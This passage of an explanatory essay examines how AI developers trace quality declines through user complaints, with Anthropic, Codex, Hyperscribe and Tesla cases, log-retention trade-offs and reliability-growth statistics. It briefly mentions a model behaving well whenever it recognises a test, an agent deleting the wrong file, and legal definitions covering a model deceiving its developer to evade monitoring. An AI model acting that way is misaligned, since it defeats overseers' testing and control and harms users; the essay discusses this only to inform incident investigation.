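The error reached 16% only in its worst hour, on August 31. Two days earlier, a routine change to load balancing, the way Anthropic spreads requests over its servers, had sent many more requests to the wrong ones. Negative reports jumped the day of the change, but the company had no clear way to connect online complaints with its recent changes and did not immediately suspect this one. A list of releases to compare with complaint dates therefore has to include routine server changes as well as new models.

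Anthropic's evaluations did not capture the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes and can still complete the task. The company also concluded that it had relied too much on noisy evaluations. Suppose a model normally completes 80% of an evaluation's 1,000 tasks, but only 60% of those sent to the wrong servers. Its overall score falls by 0.16 percentage points if 0.8% of requests are misrouted, and by 3.2 points if 16% are. Two runs of the same model without misrouting would typically differ by about 1.8 points, so even the larger fall could be mistaken for chance variation.

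That calculation assumes that the evaluation goes through the same routing as users' requests. If it doesn't, the score won't change, no matter how many tasks the evaluation contains. Anthropic said it would start running quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve its users, to catch errors of this kind.

The overlapping faults made the complaints confusing. The routing error couldn't explain complaints about Opus, and the corrupted output couldn't explain complaints from early August. An investigator who expected a single cause could have rejected both explanations, though both were correct. Routing was also "sticky", so once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up messages probably went there too. About 30% of Claude Code users active in the period had at least one misrouted message, while on Google Cloud the error affected fewer than 0.0004% of requests. A user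 who insisted that Claude had become much worse and another who noticed nothing could both have been right.

Overlapping causes can also make a successful fix look like a failure. If three bugs add 200, 80 and 40 complaints to the usual 1,000 a week, fixing the second, which affects Thai characters, lowers the total from 1,320 to 1,240. That drop is within the ordinary variation, but complaints about Thai characters, counted separately, would stop.

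The compiler bug was especially hard to reproduce because it depended on which operations ran before and after it and on whether engineers had switched on their debugging tools. The same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time. A workaround from December 2024 had also hidden the bug until August 2025, when Anthropic removed the workaround, believing it had fixed the underlying problem.

User reports helped show which models this bug affected. After finding it in Haiku 3.5, Anthropic noticed complaints about Opus 3 that fit the same pattern, and reversed the change there too. Anthropic could not reproduce the bug in Sonnet 4, so nobody has confirmed whether it affected that model, but the company reversed the change there as a precaution. That was reasonable, because undoing the change had little downside and waiting for proof would have left users exposed to a possible fault.

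Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), shows that the explanation emerged gradually. On September 9, Anthropic announced that it had fixed two bugs and was still looking into complaints about Opus 4.1. It added Opus 3 to the list of affected models on September 12 and published the account of all three bugs on September 17. In the log, Anthropic thanks users for detailed reports that helped it find and isolate the bugs.

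### Three product changes in 2026

Complaints rose again in the spring of 2026, this time about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced them to three changes in the product built around the model. Developers who used the same models directly through Anthropic's API were not affected.

| Change | In effect | Models affected | What users noticed |
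|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Claude Code seemed less intelligent |
| A bug repeatedly deleted earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour | March 26 to April 10 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tools |
| An instruction to write less | April 16 to April 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Poorer code |

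The first change, making medium effort the default, was deliberate. Some users had complained that Claude thought for so long that the program seemed frozen, and Anthropic had found in tests that medium effort was much faster and only slightly less capable. The company explained the new default in a message inside the product, but most users kept it, and many were unhappy with the results. Their complaints were accurate, but the cause was a bad decision rather than a hidden fault.

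The second change contained a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so that the model has a record of why it made each edit. Anthropic meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after an hour or more, to make resuming cheaper, but the program deleted it again on every later turn. Anthropic believes this also explains separate complaints about usage limits running out too fast, because the deletions repeatedly forced the system to reprocess text it would otherwise have stored. The same complaint can have a different cause in another product. When users of OpenAI's Codex reported this problem, OpenAI traced some of the reports to fraud-prevention systems that had wrongly restricted certain accounts.

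Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first it did not reproduce the problems through its employees' own use or its evaluations. Two unrelated experiments made the deletion bug harder to find. One ran only on the company's internal systems. The other changed how the program displayed reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Human and automated code reviews had already missed the bug, as had several kinds of software test. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week.

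Reproducing this failure also required a session left idle for an hour, which an engineer in a hurry is unlikely to try. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *GPT 5.5 seems to be degraded*, a dissatisfied user was asked to reproduce the problem in a new chat and send the chat's ID. A new chat gives investigators a clean example, but it won't reproduce a fault that appears only in old sessions.

Dates were of limited help in identifying the cause of the complaints. The fixes for the second and third changes came in versions 2.1.101 and 2.1.116, 15 version numbers apart in ten days. The third change also arrived on the same day as a new model, Opus 4.7, and during a wave of publicity. Nolan (2026) had reported on the complaints two days earlier in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*. On the day of the release, Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) described widespread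 speculation that the company had deliberately weakened Claude to save computing power. A jump in complaints that week could have come from the instruction, the model or the news.

Anthropic separated these causes by experiment. The instruction limited the model to 25 words between tool uses and 100 words in most final answers. Weeks of internal testing had shown no decline in the chosen evaluations. During the investigation, engineers ran a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the model's standing instructions to measure the effect of each, a method called ablation. One of these evaluations showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company withdrew the instruction.

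A drop of 3% is hard to measure. If the success rate falls from 70% to 67%, an engineer needs about 3,800 tasks for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the engineer runs the same tasks with and without the instruction, and the result changes for only 10% of them, about 860 tasks are enough. Anthropic didn't publish the number of tasks or a margin of error. A team that tests many lines with many evaluations will also find some drops by chance, but chance is a less likely explanation here because the result was similar for two models.

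The 3% also doesn't measure how much worse Claude Code became overall, since it concerns only the last of the three changes. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) cites Dave Kennedy, who runs the security company TrustedSec and said his team had measured a 47% drop in code quality, based on defects, security problems and completed tasks. The two figures measure different things, so neither refutes the other.

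### What users got right and wrong

Some users tried to find the cause themselves. In *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, benvanik (2026) had Claude analyze the records of 6,852 sessions containing 234,760 tool calls. The analysis linked the decline to a February change that hid the model's reasoning from users.

Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, disputed this explanation on Hacker News, where he writes as bcherny, saying that the change affected only the display. The model was still reasoning, he said, but session records on users' computers would no longer contain that reasoning. If so, the analysis had mistaken a change in the records for a change in behavior. Cherny pointed instead to the lower default effort and to adaptive thinking, a feature introduced in February that lets the model decide how long to reason. When another user said the problem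 persisted even at high effort, he asked for examples to see whether there was a fault or the answers were within normal variation.

After reading five transcripts from one user, bcherny ruled out the default effort as the cause in those sessions, because the company's logs showed that every request had used the high setting. The turns in which Claude had invented details, such as a version number, contained no reasoning, while those with deep reasoning were correct. He therefore suspected adaptive thinking and suggested switching it off. One user reported that this made a huge difference, but another soon posted more poor results. Anthropic's later list of three causes doesn't include adaptive thinking. The five transcripts were not enough to confirm that it was at fault.

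Anthropic thanked users who had sent feedback through the product or posted "specific, reproducible examples online", and said they had ultimately enabled it to find and fix the problems. It didn't say which report had led to which cause. Anthropic seems to have been less persuaded by the number of complaints. According to Nolan, the company's early statements implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame.

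Useful reports contain what an engineer needs to repeat the failure. For Claude Code, this would include the version, the model, the effort setting, how long the session had been idle, and the conversation itself. The conversation is especially important because privacy rules limited Anthropic's access to conversations that users had not reported.

### Confirmed cases and unresolved ones

Both of Anthropic's investigations are good evidence that complaints can reveal faults a developer's evaluations miss. But both concerned engineering errors that made answers worse, not a model with covert or harmful aims. Programmers notice when code doesn't work and want it fixed, but people whom a chatbot flatters or misleads may not notice or complain. Trying to reproduce the reported fault would also be much less reliable with a model that behaved well whenever it recognized a test.

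The two cases also do not show how often such investigations succeed. A company can write a detailed postmortem only after it has found a cause, and it has little reason to publicize a search that found nothing, so there may have been many more investigations than the two that were published.

In October 2025, OpenAI investigated complaints that Codex was deteriorating and published an inconclusive result. According to *Is CodeX Getting Dumber?*, a blog post by the software vendor Apidog, engineers linked user feedback to particular groups of servers, removed more than 60 optional settings to simplify the system, and tested new hypotheses every day. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reported that the team found no conclusive large issue that would explain a steady decline, but did find several smaller problems and some shifts in behavior over time, a few of them encouraged by new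 features.

That search seems to have missed at least one fault. *Ghost in the Codex Machine* (johnzfitch) gives a user's timeline of a problem in the security measures that Codex ran at startup. The first affected version appeared on October 1, 2025, a month before OpenAI published its findings. On January 8, 2026, the user reported the cause, with steps to reproduce it and measurements of its effect, and a fix followed the next day. This is one user's account, and it doesn't establish that the fault caused many of the earlier complaints. It does show that an honest and thorough search can miss a fault that is easy to fix once someone reports it well.

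### How investigated complaints divide

Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians*, describe what happened to a smaller set of comments, whether or not they exposed a fault. The comments concerned Hyperscribe, an agent that listens to medical appointments and updates the patient's chart. From September to December 2025, clinicians submitted 107 entries of feedback, of which 26 contained praise. The paper gives the following outcomes for the complaints, with the number of entries on each subject in brackets:

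| Outcome | Missing or incomplete chart entries (42) | Wrong speaker (8) | Too much or too little detail (18) | Recording controls and workflow (22) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement made | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Customer education | 2 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 7 |
| Customization request | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Feature request | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Of the 19 published outcomes, six (32%) were changes to the software. Seven (37%) were misunderstandings, in which the company judged that the system was working as designed and the clinician had expected something else. The other six were requests for a custom configuration or a new feature. Only three of the six software changes concerned what the AI wrote. The other three concerned the controls; for example, clinicians couldn't stop a recording while it was paused.

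These proportions are a weak guide to complaints in general. Some entries covered several subjects, but at least 81 of the 107 contained no praise, so the 19 outcomes cover fewer than a quarter of the complaints. If each outcome belongs to a different entry, anywhere from six to 68 of the 81 could have led to an improvement. The outcomes may also count fixes instead of complaints, since one improvement could have resolved most of the eight entries about the wrong speaker. The paper also defines a category for complex problems that need longer research, such as the mixing of data from different patients, but the table of outcomes shows no entries in it, so readers can't tell how often the most alarming kind of complaint occurred.

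Telling a fault from a misunderstanding also depends partly on judgment. Five of the seven cases of customer education concerned notes that were too detailed or too brief. Shah and colleagues point out that the right level of detail depends on the specialty, the billing rules and the clinician's own style. But several of them work for Canvas Medical, which makes Hyperscribe, and a company has an interest in attributing complaints to customer mistakes. An outside reviewer might count some of those notes as failures.

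Some complaints about Hyperscribe involved statements attributed to the wrong speaker. In one case, it recorded the psychiatric problems of a patient's father as the patient's own. The team traced such errors to vague instructions about who was speaking. It rewrote the instructions and also switched to speech-recognition software that was better at telling speakers apart. Only two more complaints about the problem followed, which suggests that the repair worked, but because the team made both changes at once, nobody can tell which was responsible.

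The overall mix of feedback improved as well. Error reports fell from 78.6% of entries in September to 30% in December, while positive comments rose from 14.3% to 45%. Shah and colleagues see this as evidence that acting on feedback improved the system. The numbers are small, since the percentages would fit as few as 14 entries in September and 20 in December. The team's tests also suggest another explanation. On 823 cases, the median score stayed between 83% and 84% through three rounds of changes to the instructions and the structure of the software, then rose to about 95% when the team switched to newer underlying models. Those tests couldn't detect improvements to the recording controls, but the new models may have improved the notes more than the fixes prompted by clinicians' complaints did.

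## What is lost when returned units and logs are discarded

The investigations at Anthropic and Canvas Medical depended partly on records of the sessions that went wrong. Many companies don't keep such records for long. A toymaker may wipe a returned toy and sell it again, and a chatbot company may delete conversations after a month, before anyone knows which ones will matter.

### What each record supports

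| Record | What an investigator can do with it | What becomes difficult without it |
|---|---|---|
| The returned unit, or the transcript of the failed conversation | Check whether the failure happened and look for its cause | Telling true reports from false ones |
| Ordinary logs, including uses that drew no complaint | Measure exposure and compare failures with normal use | Calculating a rate or recognizing what is unusual about the failures |
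| Version records, covering the model, instructions, tools, settings and hardware | Replay the failure on the system that produced it | Testing a suspected cause after an update |

A transcript alone is often not enough to replay an incident. Pan and colleagues point out that a long-running agent's next action depends on its stored task lists, permissions and credentials, and on changes it has already made elsewhere. The hardware can matter too. Anthropic runs Claude on chips from Amazon, NVIDIA and Google, and one of its three bugs in 2025 was specific to Google's chips, so a record of the model alone would not have been enough to reproduce it.

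Sidhu and colleagues also want companies to preserve the organizational context, such as who approved a change, which safeguards were in place and what risks the company had assumed. Without it, an investigator may be unable to tell a deliberate decision from an accident. They add that a company using someone else's model may be unable to monitor all user inputs, and that the memory systems of today's agents may not let investigators trace an incident to its source.

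### Why complaints need ordinary cases beside them

Suppose a chatbot company keeps 50 conversations that drew complaints about double-dose advice and deletes everything else. In 40 of the 50, the user had turned on the chatbot's memory. This is a clue only if memory is less common in other conversations about missed doses, and the company no longer has any to look at. If it had kept 500 of them, chosen at random, it might have found this:

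| | Memory on | Memory off |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints about double-dose advice | 40 | 10 |
| Random conversations about missed doses | 100 | 400 |

odds ratio = (40 × 400) / (10 × 100) = 16

The 95% interval runs from about 8 to 33. Using 5,000 ordinary conversations instead of 500 would narrow it only slightly, to 8 to 32, because most of the uncertainty comes from the ten complaints without memory. A company therefore needs only a modest number of ordinary cases, but it has to save them before it knows what it will compare. If one in 50 conversations about medicines concerns a missed dose, the company must keep about 25,000 of these conversations, chosen at random, to have 500 about missed doses.

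Selective reporting can still bias the comparison, since people who use memory may complain more. But without ordinary cases, no comparison would be possible. For the same reason, Pan et al. use published accounts of AI incidents to classify causes but not to calculate rates.

### Searching old records for a new suspicion

In June, a pharmacist's complaint leads a company to suspect that its chatbot confuses two medicines with similar names. The company wants to know whether this began with an April update. If it kept a sample of conversations from March, it can search them for both names. If it kept only the monthly total for "wrong medical advice", it can't tell, because nobody counted this mistake separately in March. OpenAI could measure how the word "goblin" spread in its models' answers only because it could still count the word in earlier answers.

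An archived copy of the old model can partly substitute for the lost logs. The company can put 10,000 typical questions about the two medicines to the March version and count the mistakes. If that version confused the medicines once in 1,000 answers, about ten mistakes should turn up. This test estimates how often the fault occurred, but it can't identify the people who received the wrong advice, so the company can't warn them.

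### Inspecting every return or only a few

Now suppose that customers return 200 foxes, and that each has a 2% chance of containing a dangerous hidden cause, such as a corrupted setting that switches off the safety filter. On average, four of the 200 will have it. If a technician inspects n foxes and always recognizes the setting, the chance of finding none is

(1 − 0.02)ⁿ

| Foxes inspected | Chance of finding no corrupted setting |
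|---|---|
| 20 | 67% |
| 50 | 36% |
| 100 | 13% |
| 200 | 1.8% |

A random sample of 20 returned foxes will miss the problem about two times in three. Inspecting all 200 will miss it less than 2% of the time, and only when none of the returned foxes has it. A clean sample of 20 is weak reassurance, since it is compatible with a corrupted setting in as many as 14% of foxes.

A toymaker that can't afford to inspect all 200 returned foxes can inspect 20 and store the other 180 without wiping them. If one of the first 20 has a corrupted setting, or a worrying complaint arrives a month later, the technician can then check the rest. Wiping a fox may even repair it by erasing the bad setting, so the next owner has no trouble and the evidence is gone.

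### Intermittent failures and masked causes

The figures in the table are for a technician who reads the toy's settings. Many would just switch it on and talk to it. If a corrupted fox misbehaves in one conversation out of 20, and the technician holds three test conversations, the chance that it behaves well in all three is 0.95³, or 86%. In that case the technician writes "no fault found". Even if technicians tested all 200 foxes this way, there would be a 56% chance that they found nothing, which is not much better than reading the settings of 20.

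The label "no fault found" therefore means little without a note of what the technician tried and for how long. If the same fox comes back from a second family with the same complaint, the first verdict was probably wrong, but nobody will notice unless the shop recorded the serial number when it resold the fox.

Sometimes a technician finds a fault but can't isolate it. If replacing the microphone and the circuit board together fixes the fox, either part could have been faulty. Reliability engineers call such a cause masked, which is a different problem from one flood of reports masking another. Suppose that of 100 returns, 40 had a bad microphone, ten had a fault in the model's behavior, and 50 had one or the other, but the technician couldn't tell which. Dividing the 50 in the same four-to-one ratio gives totals of 80 bad microphones and 20 behavioral faults.

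That division is right only if technicians find both causes equally easy to confirm. A dead microphone is easier to confirm than a behavioral fault, so the masked cases probably contain more than their share of behavioral faults. The toymaker can correct for this by thoroughly examining a random sample of the 50 masked foxes, but only if it has kept them. If six out of ten turn out to have behavioral faults, the estimate for the 50 is 30, and the total doubles from 20 to 40.

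### Two failures that began before they appeared

*Failure Analysis and Field Failures* (Mura and Cassanelli, 2007) describes two electronic parts that were first misdiagnosed. One was a power transistor in a racing car. After a day of track tests and a night switched off, it short-circuited as soon as the team switched it on again. The likely cause seemed to be a surge or a static discharge at that moment.

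The researchers removed the plastic casing, cut through the chip and found that aluminum and silicon had seeped into each other where they touched. The pattern was orderly, which required a strong current over some time, because a sudden surge would have melted the two together chaotically. The damage had therefore begun during the previous use, and the morning's short circuit was its last stage. The researchers suggest that the cause was latch-up, a condition in which current keeps flowing when it should stop, but they infer this from how often it occurs in such transistors.

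The other part was a small computer chip on the control board of a household boiler. It passed the final production tests but failed in use. The chip's manufacturer, relying on an outside laboratory's findings, blamed electrical overstress, which made the customer responsible. The laboratory had at least suggested checking whether the voltage at one pin was stable, but the manufacturer's version left that out and added only the words "such as overcurrent".

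Mura and Cassanelli found a tiny spot typical of static discharge, from which silicon had spread and gradually replaced the aluminum around it. They concluded that a discharge had started a small leak of current, which later destroyed the chip. The damage lay under a wide metal layer that could pick up electromagnetic disturbances, and a power switch was close to the board. The problem disappeared completely after a shield was added and the parts were moved further apart.

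The boiler case is the more convincing of the two because a repair based on the diagnosis worked, although the paper doesn't give the number of failures before and after. According to the paper, failure analysis can establish only the most probable cause. The paper recommends it especially to small manufacturers, which have too few failures for statistics. Developers looking for a rare behavioral fault have the same difficulty.

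The examinations also destroyed the chips, because the researchers ground them down or dissolved them layer by layer. A company with several similar returns should leave some unopened in case its first explanation of the fault is wrong.

A chatbot's failure can also appear long after its cause. If it stores a wrong detail about a user's prescription in January, it may give bad advice in March. The March transcript will show the advice but not the stored error, so the company would also need a copy of the chatbot's memory from the day of the advice to trace the cause.

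### Returned AI Pins

Returned units of the Humane AI Pin, a $700 voice-controlled device worn on clothing, may have gone to waste, but the reporting does not establish that the company wiped or scrapped any. Between May and August 2024, customers returned more pins than they bought, according to internal sales data that Gruber (2024) quotes from The Verge. Humane couldn't refurbish the returned pins because a limitation at the mobile network T-Mobile kept it from assigning a pin to a new user. The Verge called them e-waste, though one of its sources believed that Humane had not disposed of them and still hoped to solve the problem.

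Keeping the pins would have preserved only part of the evidence. 404 Media's *The Humane AI Pin* (2025) reported that Humane had sold its software to HP and that nearly every function would stop on February 28, 2025. After that, a pin could do little more than show whether its battery was charged, so it couldn't reproduce a wrong answer. The same would happen to talking toy foxes if the toymaker closed its server, so anyone who stores such products for later study needs to archive the server software and logs with them.

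### The missing crash data in Benavides v. Tesla

A Florida lawsuit depended partly on a record that Tesla had but said it didn't have. On April 25, 2019, a Tesla Model S using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, hit a parked car in Key Largo. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injured Dillon Angulo. The driver had been reaching for a dropped phone.

Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that the car automatically sent Tesla a "collision snapshot", which included what its cameras had detected. After Tesla's server confirmed receipt, the car marked its own copy for deletion, as Teslas normally did. An engineer on the Autopilot team later testified that someone at Tesla had probably deleted the copy in the central database as well.

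The plaintiffs began asking for the data in May 2023. Tesla searched its servers using two identification numbers, found some video and diagnostic logs but no snapshot, and concluded that the car had never sent one. The Florida Highway Patrol had held the car's computers for five years. The plaintiffs obtained them in August 2024, and their experts recovered the whole snapshot from the Autopilot computer, along with proof that Tesla had received it. Tesla then acknowledged that it had possessed the data from the start.

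Whether Tesla hid the file is disputed. Electrek's *Tesla withheld data, lied, and misdirected police and plaintiffs to avoid blame* (2025), based on the trial transcripts, describes a deliberate cover-up. Tesla's lawyer called the company "clumsy" but denied any impropriety. Before the trial, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida found in its *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) that Tesla had negligently failed to locate the data, but that there was not enough evidence that it had willfully withheld the data or tried to destroy it. The judge ordered Tesla to pay the plaintiffs' costs of recovering and testing the snapshot. On either account, Tesla's archive was of no use to the plaintiffs for years, and they got the data because someone outside the company had kept a second copy.

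Careless inspection could have destroyed that copy of the snapshot. Alan Moore, an engineer who testified for the plaintiffs, warned that switching on the Autopilot computer starts software updates and other automatic processes that put the snapshot at risk. The computer had already been on during a police visit to a Tesla service center in 2019, although the technician swore that he had not powered it. In 2024 the plaintiffs' side therefore insisted on working from an exact copy of the memory chip.

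The recovered data showed what the car had detected but did not settle who was to blame. In the reconstructed video, the car detects a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away, distances it would have covered in 1.9 and 1.3 seconds at the reported speed of 62 miles per hour. Tesla argued that the video proved an attentive driver would have had time to react. The plaintiffs argued that it proved the car had failed to warn the driver that the road was ending.

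In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and made it liable for $243 million. Tesla (2025) asked for a new trial, partly because the jury had heard so much about the data. It argued that its handling of a file after the crash couldn't make a defect in the car more likely, and that the plaintiffs' own experts had confirmed the relevant data was never actually deleted or corrupted. The first argument is statistically sound, since a mislaid file doesn't measure how often Autopilot fails. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that the judge upheld the verdict in February. The case was before a federal appeals court in July, when the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) filed a brief supporting Tesla.

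### The case for deletion

There are good reasons to delete records, despite the case for keeping them. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages, and some write about suicide. An archive of all conversations would contain those messages. Thieves can steal it, employees can browse it, and courts can demand it. Sidhu and her co-authors caution that privacy concerns remain even when a company uses pseudonyms or aggregates the data, and point to research on attacks that re-identify people.

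Cost is a weaker argument for discarding text logs. If a conversation takes up ten kilobytes, 100 million of them fit on an ordinary one-terabyte hard disk. Storing car video, long agent sessions and returned toys costs much more, and so does the staff time needed to protect an archive and answer legal requests for it.

A company can also keep records and restrict who may read them. In its account of the 2025 bugs, Anthropic said that internal privacy and security controls limit when engineers can see users' conversations, particularly those that users haven't submitted as feedback. This kept engineers from examining the exchanges they needed to identify or reproduce the bugs. The controls hurt users, who went on getting worse answers while the company searched. But restricted access is easier to undo than deletion, since a company can let two named engineers read 50 relevant conversations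 for a week but can't recover conversations it has erased.

OpenAI had to try the opposite policy, keeping everything, during a copyright lawsuit brought by The New York Times and other publishers. In May 2025, a federal court in New York ordered the company to keep and set apart all the output logs it would otherwise have deleted, according to Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*. The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended this duty as of September 26, but OpenAI must still preserve the logs it had already set apart. In *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), OpenAI presented its resistance as a defense of users' privacy, and said in October that the Times was still demanding a set of user data from April to September.

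Whatever the merits of the lawsuit, there is a statistical argument for the publishers' side. Where users can delete their own conversations, the ones that remain aren't a random sample. Suppose 1,000 of a million conversations contain a failure, and users delete 40% of those but only 10% of the rest. The remaining logs then contain 600 failures in about 900,000 conversations, so the failure rate appears to be 0.067% instead of 0.1%.

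A random sample of logs is enough to correct this. If an event occurs in one conversation in 10,000, a random million conversations will contain about 100 examples, enough to estimate the rate to within about 20%. To measure how often something happens, a court or regulator could order a random sample drawn before users delete anything, and leave all other conversations alone. The people in the sample would still be unable to erase what they wrote.

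### Four compromises

| Policy | What the company keeps | What it still loses |
|---|---|---|
| Random retention sample | For example, 1% of all conversations for two years | Most individual failures, and nearly all examples of the rarest faults |
| Longer retention for reported cases | The conversation, the memory and the version details | Unreported failures and any comparison with normal use |
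| Consent at the time of reporting | The full conversation, with the user's permission | Conversations of users who refuse or never report |
| Aggregate counts after deletion | Totals by version, setting and subject | Anything nobody thought to count, and all replays |

If a chatbot has 100 million conversations a week, a 1% sample contains a million of them. A fault that affects one conversation in a million will appear in the sample about once a week on average, so someone who knew what to look for would find around ten examples in ten weeks of samples. But if a particular user reports a problem a year later, there is only a 1% chance that their conversation was kept. The sample also has to be chosen at random when the conversations take place, because staff who choose afterwards will tend to keep what already seems interesting.

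Keeping reported conversations longer preserves some of the failures, and keeping a random sample provides ordinary conversations to compare them with, so the two policies work much better together than either does alone. Because some reports arrive late, the company also needs to keep every conversation for a short period. If 90% of reports arrive within three weeks of the failure, deleting all other conversations after three weeks loses the transcripts for the remaining 10%.

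Asking permission when someone reports a problem is the least intrusive policy, because the user has a reason to want the conversation read. But it skews the evidence. Suppose 100 users complain about faulty code and 100 about answers on self-harm, and 50 of the first group but only 10 of the second agree to share their conversations. The company should count complaints separately from transcripts, or it will conclude that code is five times the bigger problem. Consent from the person reporting also doesn't cover others in the conversation, such as the father whose psychiatric history Hyperscribe recorded as the patient's.

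Coarse aggregates protect privacy best but are least useful for detecting rare faults. If a company suppresses every count below ten so that nobody can recognize a person in the table, it also hides the first nine cases of any new fault.

In a 2026 pilot at Anthropic, groups at Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation organization METR each devised their own questions and received aggregate findings from about 250,000 conversations held in April and May, according to Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations*. Letting outsiders choose the questions reduces the risk that a company counts only what suits it. METR's study of Claude Code covered only consumers who had allowed Anthropic to use their data to improve its models, so it has the same weakness as other samples based on consent. Anthropic also reviewed the results before sharing them and redacted descriptions of how users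 got around its safeguards. The redactions are a sensible precaution against copycats, but they remove details an outsider would need to study how the safeguards fail.

### What the law requires

Article 19 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, such as data protection law, provides otherwise. The high-risk category includes many medical and hiring systems but not ordinary chatbots.

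Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the deadline is two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days for other cases. Providers must also inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in force since July has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028.

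California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition, which New York's RAISE Act has adopted, covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and deaths or injuries that result from stolen model weights or from loss of control of a model. It also covers one kind of behavioral fault even if no one has been hurt: a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

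These definitions leave out most of what users complain about. The European one depends mainly on harm that has already occurred, so the case of the man who checked the leaflet before taking two tablets would not count, however many other people had received the same advice. Sidhu et al. note that other high-risk industries systematically collect reports of near misses, while AI has no widely adopted system for this.

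Six months is also short compared with the time people take to seek evidence. Neima Benavides sued Tesla almost two years after the crash, and the plaintiffs first requested the crash data two years after that.

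## Judging from failure data whether fixes work

After Hyperscribe's makers changed the software, users almost stopped complaining that it had attributed statements to the wrong speaker. A drop like this is the usual evidence that a fix has worked, but complaints also drop by chance, because users give up complaining, or because different people are using the product. Reliability engineers have modeled falling failure counts since the 1960s, mostly for machines and programs whose failures people could count directly.

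### Before and after one fix

Suppose an office agent sometimes deletes the wrong file. The company confirms 12 reports of this in the 100,000 tasks before a fix and five in the 100,000 tasks after it. If the fix did nothing and people reported as before, each of the 17 reports was equally likely to come before or after the fix. The chance of five or fewer coming after it is 7%, so the drop is encouraging but could easily be luck. With twice as many reports, 24 before and ten after, the chance would be 1.2%.

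Even that calculation is too generous to the fix if the company acted because reports were high. Suppose it normally gets ten reports a month and orders a fix whenever it gets 16 or more, which happens by chance about one month in 20. After such a chance rise, the next month will bring ten reports on average even if the fix does nothing. The comparison should leave out the month that prompted the fix and use a longer period before it.

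### Growth curves

When a company makes many fixes, it can look at the whole sequence of failures. James Duane, an engineer at General Electric, did this in the early 1960s for equipment such as aircraft generators and a jet engine. He plotted the cumulative failure rate against cumulative operating hours, both on logarithmic scales, and the points fell close to straight lines. In 1974 Larry Crow, a statistician working for the US Army, turned Duane's lines into a probability model, in which failures arrive at random but at a rate that changes with use:

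expected failures by exposure t = λt^β

The failure rate at time t is λβt^(β−1), where λ sets the scale and β sets the trend. If β is 1, failures arrive at a constant rate. If β is below 1, they become less frequent, which engineers call reliability growth. If β is above 1, they become more frequent.

Amrit Goel and Kazu Okumoto proposed a different curve for software in 1979:

expected failures by exposure t = a(1 − e^(−bt))

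Here a is the number of faults that would eventually cause a failure, and b is the rate at which each does so. The model assumes a finite number of faults, each of which causes one failure before engineers remove it. As fewer faults remain, the curve flattens and failures practically stop. Crow's curve never flattens completely, so it always predicts further failures.

Suppose the office agent deletes the wrong file ten times in its first 100,000 tasks, and engineers make a fix each time. The failures come after 1, 3, 6, 11, 18, 27, 39, 54, 72 and 95 thousand tasks. For Crow's model, the best estimate of β is the number of failures divided by the sum of ln(T/t) over all of them, where T is the total exposure and t the exposure at each failure:

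β = 10 / 18.1 = 0.55

The current failure rate is β times the average rate, or about one failure in 18,000 tasks instead of one in 10,000. However, the 95% interval for β runs from 0.27 to 0.94, so ten failures are barely enough to rule out the possibility that the agent isn't improving. Fitting the Goel–Okumoto model to the same failures gives a = 11.2 and b = 0.023 per thousand tasks, which implies only about one fault is left.

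| Tasks completed | Actual failures | Power-law model | Goel–Okumoto model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 5 | 4.6 | 4.8 |
| 50,000 | 7 | 6.8 | 7.6 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 200,000 | not yet known | 14.7 | 11.0 |
| 1,000,000 | not yet known | 35.7 | 11.2 |

The curves fit the past about equally well, but their predictions for the number of failures in the next 900,000 tasks differ by a factor of more than 20. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, wrote that no single growth model is accurate in all circumstances and that nobody can choose the best one in advance. They propose comparing each model's earlier predictions with what happened next. Fitted to the first 50,000 tasks, the power law predicts 3.4 more failures by task 100,000, and Goel–Okumoto predicts 0.5. Three occurred, which is a good reason to trust the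 power law more for this agent.

### How fading complaints imitate progress

Both models need failures, and a company that relies on complaints has only reports. Suppose a chatbot fails 1,000 times every week, and engineers' fixes make no difference. In the first week, users report 10% of the failures, and from then on the reporting rate falls in proportion to t^(−0.3), where t is the number of weeks:

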